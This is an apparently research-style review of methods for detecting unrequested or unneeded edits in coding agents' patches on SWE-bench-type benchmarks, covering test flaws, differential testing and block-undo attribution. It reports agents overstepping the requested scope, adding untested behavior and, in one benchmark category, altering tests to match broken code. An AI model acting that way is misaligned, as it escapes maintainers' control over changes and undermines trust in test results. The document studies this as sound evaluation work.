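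Human developers' bug fixes can also introduce unintended behavior and break existing regression tests, which is the starting point of Tang, Wang and Mao's *Will This Bug-fixing Change Break Regression Testing?* *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software engineering agents, separates several kinds of faulty fix from overreach. It has one category for changes to the wrong component, such as correcting a program's output when the input was at fault, and another for partial fixes, such as updating the JSON format but not the XML.

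*OmniCode* puts unrelated edits in a third category, along with leftover merge text, syntax errors and tests altered to match a broken implementation. A patch in that category shows a lack of discipline or care, but the label alone doesn't establish that the agent did more than was requested.

A correct fix can also expose an old bug. Wu and colleagues mention a documented case in which a valid patch for one bug triggered an unrelated defect already in the program. Something similar could happen in the catalogue package, where the old `fetch_all` never processed a partly filled page. Once the fix lets the program reach that page, an old error in the code that handles partly filled pages could crash a test. The agent's patch caused the failure in the sense that the test passed before, but the faulty line isn't in the patch.

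A test can fail even when nothing is wrong with the program. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail because of the environment, such as the operating system or Python version. An easy way to check for this is to run the same test on the reference patch in the same environment.

#### Outdated expectations

A test may also require behavior that the request was meant to change. If an old test required a search with 45 results to return 40, any correct fix would break it. SWE-bench excludes the obvious cases, because a test that the developer's own fix breaks is on neither the fail-to-pass nor the pass-to-pass list.

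Selecting only tests that pass with the developer's fix doesn't remove tests that another valid fix would fail. Suppose the developer calculates the number of pages from the total number of results, while the agent keeps requesting pages until one comes back short or empty. For a search with 40 results, at 20 per page, the developer's version makes two requests and the agent's makes three. Both return the right results, but an old test that requires exactly two requests will fail on the agent's version.

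It is unclear whether the third request is overreach. It doesn't meet the definition of an unrequested edit, because it is part of how the agent carried out the requested change. But a maintainer who pays for each request might still reject the patch because of the added cost, even though the issue set no limit on requests.

#### Tests stricter than the request

Some tests fail because the patch lacks a detail the agent had no way of knowing, such as the function name `get_annotation` in the pylint task. OpenAI found tests that enforced specific implementation details in 35.5% of the difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. In one Django task, the tests require a new `edit_only` parameter, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task after recalling from its training data that Django 4.1 had introduced that parameter.

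OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose task descriptions include extra requirements to make the tasks clearer. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected real limitations in the models.

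An automated filter first checked the task descriptions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to each repository ran tests and examined how models had failed, repeating this several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis.

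The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken, and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It sorted the problems into four types:

- tests that enforce implementation details missing from the prompt
- prompts that leave out requirements which the tests enforce and an agent couldn't reasonably infer
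- tests that check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes pass
- prompts that point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a case from a project called OpenLibrary. The task description called for a single space, but the hidden test required two. An agent that followed the description exactly would fail, and nobody could tell from the log whether its patch had damaged the program.

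Three of the four types can make a correct patch fail, while the fourth, tests that check too little, can let an incorrect patch pass. The engineers chose this fourth problem most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review assigned it to 4.1%. Subtracting those tasks from each review's total leaves between 23% and 25% of the benchmark with a flaw that could fail a patch for doing what the prompt asked. The two reviews therefore agree more closely on unfair failures than their totals suggest, although the subtraction is approximate because some tasks had several problems.

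A pass rate of 80.3% leaves about 144 failed tasks, which is fewer than either review judged to be broken. The audit doesn't report how many of those failures were on broken tasks, but the overlap is probably large because the filter flagged tasks based on models' failed attempts. A failed task on this benchmark is weak evidence that an agent did anything wrong, and even weaker evidence that it made an unrequested edit.

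The extra requirements in SWE-Bench Pro also make it harder to judge which edits were requested. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that these requirements often include implementation details that no test checks. An agent that adds code to meet one of them is following its instructions.

Adding tests to catch more unrequested edits can make the strictness problem worse. The SWE-ABS project generated new tests for SWE-bench Verified, using the reference patches as a guide. Wu and colleagues report that its developers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on behavior specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before the main evaluation, which would otherwise have penalized agents for solving a problem differently from the original developer.

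## Running the agent's patch and the developer's patch side by side

A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same input and reports any difference. Nobody has to work out the correct output beforehand, because the test compares the two versions with each other. In the library catalogue example, a search that includes a malformed record number stops with an error under the developer's patch but not under the agent's. Comparing the two runs exposes the agent's wider exception handler, even if no test in the project uses such a number.

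Differential testing compares how the two versions behave, so nobody has to write an assertion, but someone still has to find an input on which they differ. A difference also doesn't show which version is right, or whether the agent did something the task didn't ask for.

### How PatchDiff searches for differences

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff, in which a language model writes the differential tests. They ran it on the 877 accepted patches that they had also checked against every developer test. For each patch, PatchDiff goes through six steps:

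1. Skip the patch if it is identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
2. Run all the project's test files on both versions, and record the chain of function calls from each test to any function that either patch modified. The first function in the chain outside the test code becomes a target. Developers' tests call it directly, so the developers probably have definite expectations about its behavior.
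3. Keep at most ten targets, choosing those with the shortest chains.
4. Give the model both patches, the target function and the related code, with instructions to write a test file that passes under one patch and fails under the other. The model, GPT-4o mini, makes ten attempts per target.
5. If an attempt shows no difference and some of its tests fail under both patches, send it back to the model for repair, up to twice.
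6. Discard tests that enter the program through a function other than the target. Run the rest 20 times on each version, and keep a test only if it passes all 20 runs on one version and fails at least once on the other.

Running each test 20 times removes many unstable tests, but the rule requires only one failure on the failing version. A test that fails at random 5% of the time on either patch has a 46% chance of meeting the condition. Tests of a single function are probably rarely that unstable, though a few of the reported differences could be noise.

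PatchDiff chooses its targets from existing call chains, which limits the unrequested edits it can find. In the catalogue package, the existing tests call `fetch_all`, which uses the helper in `records.py`. This makes `fetch_all` a target, and a model given the new exception handler might well generate a test with a malformed record. No existing test reaches the new module `cache.py`, so PatchDiff would leave it untested. The timeout is a constant outside any function, so it produces no target of its own.

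Wang and colleagues also tried Pynguin and CoverUp, two tools that generate tests to cover as much code as possible. On the 133 patches that all three tools could handle, PatchDiff found differences in 56 and the other two found none, partly because Pynguin produced tests for only three of the patches and CoverUp for 40.

### How often accepted patches behave differently

PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 accepted patches, or 29.6%, behave differently from the reference patch. The rate was similar for all three agents, from 27.2% for OpenHands to 32.2% for LearnByInteract. Of these 260 patches, 215 had passed every developer test in the project (an average of 82.7% per agent).

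The true number of differing patches must be higher, because PatchDiff found a difference in only 45 of the 68 patches that had failed another developer test. Adding the 23 it missed brings the total to at least 283 patches, or 32%.

To learn what caused the differences, Wang and colleagues sampled 77 differing patches. They divided each patch into "atomic semantic changes", sets of edits that each add or modify one behavior. They then matched the changes in the agent's patch with those in the reference patch that affect the same behavior, and identified which change had caused the difference.

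| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches change the same behavior, but in different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
| The agent changed a behavior that the developer left alone | 21 (27.3%) |
| The two patches have no behavior change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| The developer changed a behavior that the agent left alone | 4 (5.2%) |

Of the 21 patches with extra behavior, 13 handle additional situations, for example by adding a special case or a safety check. The other eight change the program's existing logic, such as the way it calculates a value.

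In the task sympy-14711, the agent's patch added behavior that the reference patch lacks by changing how the function `_check_vector` handles an input of 0. The function checks the inputs to vector operations, so the change can affect any operation that relies on it, including ones unrelated to the issue. But this difference doesn't prove that the edit was unrequested, because the agent may have used it to make the fix work.

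Extra behavior was about five times as common as missing behavior. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents tend to add changes rather than omit necessary ones, but the sample favors that result. All 77 patches had passed the fail-to-pass tests, which reject many patches that leave something out, whereas a patch that adds something fails only if the addition breaks a listed test.

If the sample is representative, about 8% of all accepted patches contain an extra behavior change that PatchDiff can expose.

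### Which differences were faults

Wang and colleagues also judged whether each of the 77 patches was correct, using the issue text, the code and the test results. They found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

Eleven of the incorrect patches broke unrelated functionality while making the fix. In sympy-22714, for example, the original bug made the library reject ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when a setting called `evaluate` was off. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the library also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. This patch was a clumsy fix rather than an unrequested edit. Six other patches fixed only part of the problem, and two contained plain coding errors, such as catching an exception type that the code never defined.

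The remaining three incorrect patches contained irrelevant behavior changes. One was LearnByInteract's patch for django-15104, which was meant to stop Django from failing when it tried to delete the key `to` from a dictionary that didn't contain it. The patch fixes the bug by deleting the key only if it exists, but it also repeats the line `fields_def.append(deconstruction)`, which puts duplicate items in the list `fields_def`. The issue didn't ask for duplicates and the fix doesn't need them, yet the patch passed all of the task's tests.

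Three patches out of 77 would correspond to about 1% of all accepted patches. But Wang and colleagues attributed eight of the 22 incorrect patches to extra behavior, so at least five of those eight must be among the clumsy fixes, partial fixes or coding errors. Eight of the 21 patches with extra behavior (38%) were therefore incorrect, compared with 14 of the other 56 (25%). With so few patches, that gap could be due to chance.

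Half of the 22 incorrect patches had passed every developer test. Wang and colleagues extrapolate from the sample to all the differing patches and estimate that 11% of accepted patches are incorrect. Wu and colleagues point out that this estimate depends on the 77 sampled patches being typical of the rest.

The 51 undecided patches differ from the reference patches in details that the issues don't specify. In matplotlib-25311, a user couldn't save a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects, because the figure contained a canvas object that pickle can't store. CodeStory's patch replaces the canvas with `None` when saving and leaves it as `None` after loading. The reference patch looks the canvas up whenever the program needs it, so it remains available. The issue doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available after loading.

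These 51 patches shouldn't be treated as suspected scope violations. Any fix for the Matplotlib bug has to do something about the canvas, so CodeStory's choice, even if it was a poor one, was part of the requested change. A patch judged correct can still overreach, because Wang and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it met the issue's requirements without introducing errors, which a patch with a harmless extra feature could do. A reviewer has to trace a difference to an unrequested edit before calling it a scope violation.

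### Comparing the new code with the old

For some edits, the old code is a better basis for comparison than the developer's patch. A refactoring restructures code without changing what it does, so any difference from the old behavior is a fault. The same applies when an agent tidies a function that nobody asked it to touch.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often language models break code this way. They prompted six models to make short Python programs faster or simpler, and to return the code unchanged if the models couldn't do so safely. A fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs, then produced 2,000 valid inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each longer program. They counted a refactoring as equivalent only if its output matched the original's on every input.

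After excluding code that timed out or didn't compile, Dristi and Dwyer had 3,538 refactorings. Of these, 933 (26%) changed the program's behavior. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Simplifying the code changed its behavior about as often as trying to speed it up. The tests supplied with the programs missed 202 of the 933 changes (22%). Having more tests made little difference. One set of problems averaged 21 tests each and another averaged three, but in both sets the tests missed about 22% of the altered programs.

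All six models are much weaker than those in current coding agents, which probably break code less often. But the programs were far simpler than a real repository, and the share of faulty refactorings rose from 22% on the easiest set to 32% on the hardest.

#### Checking a difference against the stated intent

Most patches are supposed to change behavior, so a comparison with the old code will also report the requested fix. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) presents Testora, which checks each difference against the stated purpose of a pull request. Testora has a language model write up to 40 tests, runs them on the code before and after the change, and reruns any test that shows a difference.

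The model then receives the pull request's title, description and discussion along with the two outputs. It answers five questions:

- Is the difference more than a minor change in wording or formatting?
- Could randomness explain it?
- Does the test use only the project's public functions?
- Are the test's inputs legal?
- Does the new output match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference as unintended only if none of the answers excuses it.

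One regression it found was in scipy, a library for scientific computing. A pull request that added support for more array types to the function `differential_entropy` also changed its result for one list of numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The maintainers merged the pull request without noticing this. Across four Python projects, Pradel found 19 such regressions and 11 cases where a change unintentionally fixed a bug. Developers confirmed 10 of the 13 regressions Pradel reported.

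The judgment about intent is much less reliable than the comparison. Pradel labeled 164 differences by hand, 25 of them as unintended. Testora caught 15 of the 25 (60%) and raised about 11 false alarms, so 58% of its reports were right. When Pradel replaced the five questions with a single question about intent, the model caught 91% of the unintended differences, but only 24% of its reports were right.

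These were ordinary pull requests rather than benchmark tasks. To use Testora on an agent's patch, a grader should supply the original issue and leave out any description the agent wrote. Otherwise, a description that says "also shortened the timeout" would make an unrequested edit look intended. Testora would also report mistakes in the requested work, such as the scipy error.

#### Reaching the changed code

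*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) extends Testora so that its tests run more of the changed code. It traces calls backward from a changed internal function to public functions that lead to it, then includes instructions for importing and calling them in the model's prompt. After running the model's tests, it marks the changed lines that no test has reached and prompts for another round. It stops when the tests cover every changed line or a round brings no improvement.

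DiffTestGen measures progress by what Hu and colleagues call union coverage. If a change affects *n*<sub>old</sub> executable lines in the old version and *n*<sub>new</sub> in the new one, and a test runs *c*<sub>old</sub> and *c*<sub>new</sub> of them, then

$$\text{union coverage} = \frac{c_{\text{old}} + c_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}.$$

The formula needs both versions because deleted lines exist only in the old code and added lines only in the new.

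Across 463 pull requests, DiffTestGen reached an average union coverage of 90.7% and exposed a difference in 78.2%. Of the 439 from Pradel's dataset, it found differences in 350, compared with 251 for Testora using the same model. Adding instructions for reaching the changed code helped Testora much more than adding tests. The instructions raised its total to 330, while five times as many tests raised it only to 277.

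In 70 of the 350 pull requests, only DiffTestGen found a difference. Testora's classifier flagged seven of these as regressions, and Hu and colleagues confirmed five by hand. In 69 others, which were mostly refactorings, type annotations and compatibility adjustments, none of the tools found a difference. Running the agent's and developer's patches side by side would probably not reveal an unrequested edit of that kind either.

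The choice of model also seems to greatly affect how many differences these tools find. Testora found differences in 19% of pull requests in Pradel's original run, which used GPT-4o mini, and in 57% of a similar set when Hu and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 mini. PatchDiff also used GPT-4o mini, so with a newer model it would probably find differences in more than 29.6% of the accepted patches.

### When the reference patch is only one valid answer

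The main objection to PatchDiff is that it treats one developer's solution as the standard, although most bugs can be fixed in several ways. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast patched programs run, found at least two different correct solutions in 77% of cases. In 11%, four models and the developer each produced a different patch. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), which compares where agents and developers edit, acknowledges that its method gives a low score to a valid fix made in a different place from the developer's.

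This problem is bigger when comparing code than when comparing behavior, because two patches can look different and still do the same thing. PatchDiff reported no difference for 70% of the patches it examined. But tests can also be too strict about behavior.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran tests written by coding agents against 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. GPT-5.6's tests rejected 89% of the incorrect patches, the most of any model's, but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. One task was to fix a bug that stopped the web server Caddy from starting when the setting `default_bind` listed several addresses. GPT-5.6's test failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch, as it should. But it also checked that an empty `default_bind` caused an error, which neither the issue nor the official tests required, and it rejected about half of the correct patches.

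Some of those rejections may have been justified. Lu and colleagues labeled a patch correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so the patches they labeled correct could include unrequested edits that those tests missed.

When people could reach a verdict, a patch that behaved differently from the reference was usually wrong. Wang and colleagues judged 22 of 26 such patches to be incorrect, but could not decide on another 51. Wu and colleagues describe a similar check on 257 Java patches that earlier researchers had labeled correct. Generated tests found 16 differences from the reference patches, of which ten revealed mistaken labels and six were false alarms. A difference is therefore a good reason to inspect a patch, but too many cases remain undecided to justify rejecting patches automatically.

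Also running the same input on the unpatched code would make the comparison depend less on the developer's patch. Three of Wang and colleagues' examples show how this could help. The results in the table are inferred from the code and issue descriptions.

| Task and input | Original code | Reference patch | Agent's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| sympy-22714: create a point with an imaginary coordinate while `evaluate` is off | error | error | accepts the point |
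| matplotlib-25311: save a figure and load it again | error | canvas available | canvas is `None` |
| sympy-23262: write an empty tuple as Python code | `()` | `(,)` | `()` |

In sympy-22714, only the agent's patch changed the result, so a reviewer should look closely at it. In matplotlib-25311, both patches had to change the result and changed it differently, which suggests a design choice. In sympy-23262, only the developer's patch changed the result, to `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. PatchDiff would count the agent's patch as different even though the developer's patch is wrong.

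A test result that changes only under the agent's patch doesn't prove that the agent made an unrequested edit. The change could come from a clumsy fix, as in sympy-22714, or from something the issue requested and the developer left out. If the agent's patch contains several edits, comparing whole patches doesn't show which edit caused the difference.

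## Undoing each block of a patch and rerunning the tests

To find the edit behind a difference, Goel and colleagues undo edits one at a time, a method they call Delta Residue Attribution. They start with a patch that already resolves its task, split it into blocks, undo one block and rerun the task tests. They count the block as needed if any test now fails and as unneeded if every test still passes. They then restore the block and move on to the next one.

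The method descends from delta debugging, a technique for shrinking whatever makes a program fail. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* gives the example of a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. An algorithm repeatedly removed parts of the page and checked whether the browser still crashed, which reduced 896 lines of HTML to the one line that caused the failure. Goel and colleagues instead look for the parts of a patch that can be removed with the tests still passing.

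### How a block gets its grade

A block is a run of adjacent changed lines in one file. Runs separated by a single unchanged line form one block, and a new or deleted file is one block however long it is. Let *a* be the agent's patch, *U* the set of its blocks, and *a* ⊖ *u* the patch with block *u* undone. Then

$$n(u) = 1 - \text{resolved}(a \ominus u)$$

is 1 for a needed block and 0 for an unneeded one, and the needed share of the patch is

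$$\text{NP}(a) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} n(u).$$

NP stands for "necessity precision".

Of the four blocks in the invented `parse_date` patch, only the fix makes the test fail when undone by itself. The needed share is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 25%.

The library catalogue patch gets the same score because the paging fix is the only one of its four changes whose removal makes the task tests fail.

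Grading resets the test files, so undoing a test edit can't change the result. Goel and colleagues' main figure therefore covers only blocks of program code. A score that included test edits would mostly measure how many tests a model writes.

### Unneeded, undetected and unrequested

These three words describe different properties of an edit:

- An edit is *unneeded* if the task tests all still pass after someone undoes it.
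- A change in behavior is *undetected* if no task test fails because of it.
- An edit is *unrequested* if it goes beyond the task, whatever the tests do.

Rerunning the tests is enough to show that a block is unneeded. Finding a behavior change that the tests miss requires an input that produces different behavior, and deciding whether an edit is unrequested requires reading the issue.

Because the patch resolved the task, all the task tests pass with an unneeded block in place. They also pass without it. Since the results are the same, they provide no evidence for or against the block, and in particular they don't show that it was unrequested.

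| | Tests pass without the block (unneeded) | A test fails without the block (needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | code for a part of the issue that no test checks | the tested part of the fix |
| Unrequested | the shorter timeout in the catalogue patch | code for a bug that the tests cover but the issue doesn't mention |

In the sympy task about `nthroot_mod`, a block can be both needed and unrequested because the task's text omits two of the issues that the developer fixed. If the tests cover those two issues, the code that fixes them counts as needed, even though an agent working from the text had no reason to write it.

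An agent can also put an unrequested change in the same block as the fix. Suppose the catalogue agent had set its shorter timeout inside the lines it rewrote to fetch the last page. Undoing that block would remove both the fix and the shorter timeout, so a test would fail and the timeout would count as needed.

### Blocks that depend on each other

If undoing any single block of a patch makes a test fail, the patch is what Zeller calls 1-minimal. The tests might still pass with two or more blocks undone together. Ruling that out would require a test run for every combination of blocks, which is more than a million runs for a patch with 20 blocks.

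When blocks depend on each other, undoing them one at a time can wrongly mark them as needed or unneeded. Suppose an agent unnecessarily renames a function and updates its only caller, which is in another file. Undoing either edit alone leaves a call to a function that doesn't exist. If a test runs that call, both blocks count as needed, although undoing them together would break nothing. Now suppose the agent adds two checks that each catch the same bad input. The tests still pass when only one check is removed, so both count as unneeded, but removing both would bring the bug back.

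Redundant pairs like the two checks seem to be rare. When Goel and colleagues removed all the unneeded code blocks from each patch at once, 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed. They used a stricter definition of "unneeded" that also takes untested behavior into account. They have no comparable figure for pairs like the renamed function and its caller.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by removing edits in groups. It first tries to remove everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then all the remaining edits to one file, and finally single edits. If the tests still pass after a removal, it continues from the smaller patch. It can repeat each stage until it can remove nothing more, because an edit sometimes becomes removable only after another is gone. On Linux kernel repairs, repeating the stages produced the same patch as running them once in 96.4%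 of cases.

### How much of the code in accepted patches is unneeded

Goel and colleagues applied their method to patches from 18 models, all run in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They also graded the developers' own patches. In the table, "extra edits" are the unneeded blocks plus the test edits that grading can't assess.

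| | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' resolved patches | 6,728 | 932 |
| Average needed share of code blocks, agents | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Average needed share of code blocks, developers | 86.4% | 78.5% |
| Extra edits: tests | 61% | 26% |
| Extra edits: program code | 21% | 58% |
| Extra edits: documentation | 13% | 12% |

DeepSWE tasks mostly add new features, and their patches have about six times as many blocks.

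On SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code blocks in an average patch are unneeded. The share is higher in larger patches. More than half of the patches have only one code block, which is needed by definition because the task can't be resolved without it, and these patches lower the average. Across all patches, 3,987 of roughly 15,200 code blocks are unneeded, or about 26%. In developers' patches, 434 of 1,317 blocks are unneeded, or 33%.

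The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 0.86 times as many lines of program code. Most of the extra lines are in tests.

The share of needed blocks can also be low because the tests cover too little. In a smaller check on SWE-Bench Pro, only about half of the developers' code blocks were needed to pass the tests, compared with about 60% of the blocks from two models. The developers' patches there are large, and the tests leave much of what they do unchecked, so this result doesn't show that half of the developers' work was unrequested.

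Models that solve similar shares of tasks can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the share of blocks that were needed had almost no correlation with the share of tasks solved (−0.10). On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

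#### When agents write the unneeded code

Mathai and colleagues attribute the unneeded edits to the agent's search for a solution, in which it tries an edit, runs the tests, then tries something else without removing the failed attempt. In one kernel repair, an agent changed 21 lines when the fix required only three.

Goel and colleagues traced each block to the step in the agent's session that last changed it. Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, 83% came from steps where the agent wrote the fix and 11% from steps where it later revised the fix. Another 154 blocks (4%) came from steps where it explored the code, reproduced the bug or tested a hypothesis. Most of the unneeded code was already present when the agent's own tests first passed, so stopping the agent then would have prevented very little of it.

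Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the steps were labeled. Goel and colleagues used an AI judge and told it to call a step a fix if the agent treated the change as part of its intended solution. An early attempt that the agent later abandoned could therefore count as a fix. The studies also examined different agents. On SWE-bench Verified, half of the lines that Mathai and colleagues removed were in scratch scripts left behind by an agent using the older model Claude Sonnet 4. Goel and colleagues found that such scripts almost never survive in the patches they studied.

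### Checking unneeded blocks for changes in behavior

Rerunning the tests can't distinguish a harmless leftover from a block that changes the program's behavior, so Goel and colleagues added a second check. For each unneeded code block, they gave GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the diff from undoing the block, but not the task tests or the developer's patch. The model wrote short scripts, called probes, that run the changed code on chosen inputs and print the results.

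They ran each probe on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the block, and on the developer's version. The agent's two versions differ only by that block, so any difference in their probe results must come from it, whereas PatchDiff compares two whole patches. As a control, they probed 112 needed blocks and found a difference for every one.

| How the developer's version behaves where the probes show a difference | Unneeded code blocks |
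|---|---|
| Like the patch without the block | 1,586 (44.6%) |
| Like the full patch | 1,263 (35.5%) |
| Like neither | 169 (4.7%) |
| Mixed results | 133 (3.7%) |
| The probes found no difference | 408 (11.5%) |
| Total | 3,559 |

Undoing the block changed the program's behavior in 3,151 cases, or 88.5%. The task tests had passed both with and without each of these blocks.

In the 1,263 cases where the developer's version behaves like the full patch, the agent and the developer made the same change and no task test checks it. These blocks are probably part of the intended fix, and a tool that deleted them as unneeded would damage the patch.

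The 1,586 blocks whose behavior the developer's version lacks are much better candidates for unrequested edits. They make up about a tenth of the code blocks in the accepted patches. The catalogue patch's exception handler would probably fall into this group if a probe used a malformed record number.

Goel and colleagues label this group "unrequested", but the probes, like PatchDiff, show only that the developer didn't make the same change. Someone would still have to compare each block with the issue to tell whether it was requested.

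The 88.5% figure also depends on the model that writes the probes. GPT-6.1 Sol was told which lines had changed and searched for inputs that would expose the changes, some of which may never occur in practice. Claude Opus 5.5 probed 388 of the same blocks and found a change in behavior in 81% of them, compared with 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The probes may also have missed changes in the blocks where they found no difference.

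### Why the comparison with developers changes sign

Agents appear slightly more disciplined than developers on SWE-bench Verified when judged by the task tests alone. Developers appear more disciplined once the probes are added, but a third way of counting again favors agents.

| A code block counts as needed if | Developers' average | Agents' average | Agents minus developers |
|---|---|---|---|
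| a task test fails without it | 86.4% | 88.7% | +2.3 points |
| a task test fails without it, or the developer's version shares the behavior it adds | 97.0% | 92.5% | −4.5 points |
| a task test fails without it, or undoing it changes any probed behavior | 97.0% | 97.8% | +0.8 points |

The rule in the middle row corrects for thin tests by counting untested parts of the fix as needed. But it uses the developer's patch as the standard, so every developer block that changes behavior automatically counts as needed. The rule reclassified all 363 of the developers' behavior-changing blocks that had been counted as unneeded, but only 1,263 of the agents' 3,151. This raised the developers' average by 10.6 points and the agents' by 3.8, so the agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

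The rule in the bottom row counts any change in behavior as needed, whether an agent or a developer made it. This applies the same standard to both, but it also counts every unrequested edit with a visible effect as needed.

None of the three rules compares a block with the text of the issue. Developers also go beyond the issue, as Jimenez and colleagues noticed when they built SWE-bench, and the middle rule treats their additions as necessary. The sign of the gap therefore can't establish whether agents make more unrequested edits than developers, though it does show that agents' patches contain a good deal of untested behavior that the developers' patches lack.

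### Blocks outside the functions the developer changed

A block's location provides a rough check that doesn't depend on probes. Of the 14,591 code blocks that Goel and colleagues compared with the developers' patches, 2,607 (18%) lie outside every function that the developer touched. For about 1,600 of these (62%), the tests still pass when the block is undone, compared with about 18% of blocks inside functions that the developer also changed.

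Undoing any one of the other 1,000 or so outside blocks makes the tests fail, so an edit in an unexpected place is often part of a working fix. For example, an agent may have fixed the problem in a calling function, while the developer fixed the function it calls.

Looking only at which functions an agent edited would also miss many unneeded changes. Goel and colleagues found that 57% of the unneeded blocks in this comparison are in functions the developer changed too, where agents had added extra behavior or checks that do nothing. If an agent fixes a function and also changes how it handles some unrelated input, a list of edited functions won't show the second change.

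They used location as a substitute for human judgment because no person has yet labeled the blocks. They prepared 80 blocks for people to mark as required or as over-editing, and had two AI models label them first. The models agreed on 72 of the 80, but maintainers might disagree with them, so we still don't know what share of the unneeded blocks a maintainer would want removed.

The sample also leaves out every patch that failed its task tests. If an unrequested edit broke a pass-to-pass test, the task was unresolved and the patch was excluded. The results therefore describe extra code that passed the tests, and can't be used to calculate how often the tests detect unrequested edits.

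### Deleting whatever the tests pass without

Deleting unneeded blocks would clean up a patch if all of them were unwanted. Goel and colleagues tried this with a tool that undoes a block, reruns chosen tests, and leaves the block out if they pass. The tool used only tests that would be available before a benchmark graded the patch. The researchers then decided which deletions were mistakes using the stronger rule, which combines the task tests with the developer's behavior.

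Pass-to-pass tests are a poor way to decide which code blocks to delete. By definition, they all passed on the original code, so they would also pass if someone deleted the agent's whole patch. The tool never removes a patch's last code block, but that does little to protect needed code. Across 6,724 patches, pruning with pass-to-pass tests alone removed 4,047 code blocks, of which 2,540 (63%) were needed. Afterward, 19% of the patches failed the stronger check.

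Adding the agent's own tests helps because they usually exercise the requested change. The first three rows of this table cover the 2,495 patches for which Goel and colleagues could reliably rerun the agent's tests. The last row covers 6,345 patches and shows a method that chooses what to delete without using tests.

| What decides which code blocks to delete | Blocks deleted | Deleted blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks found |
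|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-to-pass tests | 1,220 | 22.0% | 45.3% |
| The agent's own tests | 997 | 39.6% | 66.5% |
| Both sets of tests | 863 | 46.3% | 67.3% |
| A model reading the issue and the diff | 1,238 | 65.7% | 35.5% |

Even with both sets of tests, more than half of the deletions were mistakes, and 10.9% of the patches no longer resolved their tasks. Most of the wrongly deleted blocks implemented behavior that none of those tests exercised.

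An agent's own tests can also prevent an unrequested edit from being removed. If the agent adds a type check that nobody asked for and writes a test for it, deleting the check makes that test fail. In a simulation covering all 6,724 patches, the agents' own tests prevented the removal of 617 of the 2,717 unneeded blocks, or 23%.

For the audit in the last row, Goel and colleagues gave each patch and its issue to the model that wrote the patch, or to a closely related model, and asked it to justify every change. The models removed the changes they couldn't justify. They missed nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code, but their deletions were more often correct, and they broke only 1.8% of the patches.

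In the audit, the models dropped 40.5% of the blocks whose behavior the developer's version lacks, but only 14.7% of those whose behavior it shares. The task tests can't distinguish these two groups, because they still pass when any one of the blocks is undone. Comparing the change with the request evidently gave the models some information about scope that the test results didn't contain.

Mathai and colleagues had better results from pruning with tests. They used the tests that the agent had written and run during its session, and removed 20% of the changed lines in existing files. After pruning, 327 of 330 patches still passed the hidden fail-to-pass tests, and 18 had become identical to the developer's fix. But they didn't use the pass-to-pass tests in this evaluation, so their results wouldn't necessarily show whether pruning had removed code that protected existing behavior.

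A smaller patch isn't necessarily safer. In *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) studied two early repair tools on 956 faulty student programs. They let the tools use one set of tests and graded the patches with another. The patches often broke behavior that the first set barely tested, and cutting the patches down to the necessary changes didn't reduce the damage. Pruning an agent's patch can likewise leave a needed block that breaks behavior the tests don't check.

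### Planting faults in the agents' code

Undoing a block shows whether the tests detect its absence. To find out whether tests would also detect a mistake inside a block, Goel and colleagues created mutants by planting small faults in agent-written code, such as a changed constant or a deleted statement. They ran several sets of tests on each mutant. A set detected a mutant if any of its tests passed on the agent's patch but failed on the mutant.

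The evaluation covered 1,962 mutants from patches for 271 tasks. Another 115 tasks failed the initial checks, mostly because of software environment differences for astropy, Django and Sphinx, so those projects have less weight in the results.

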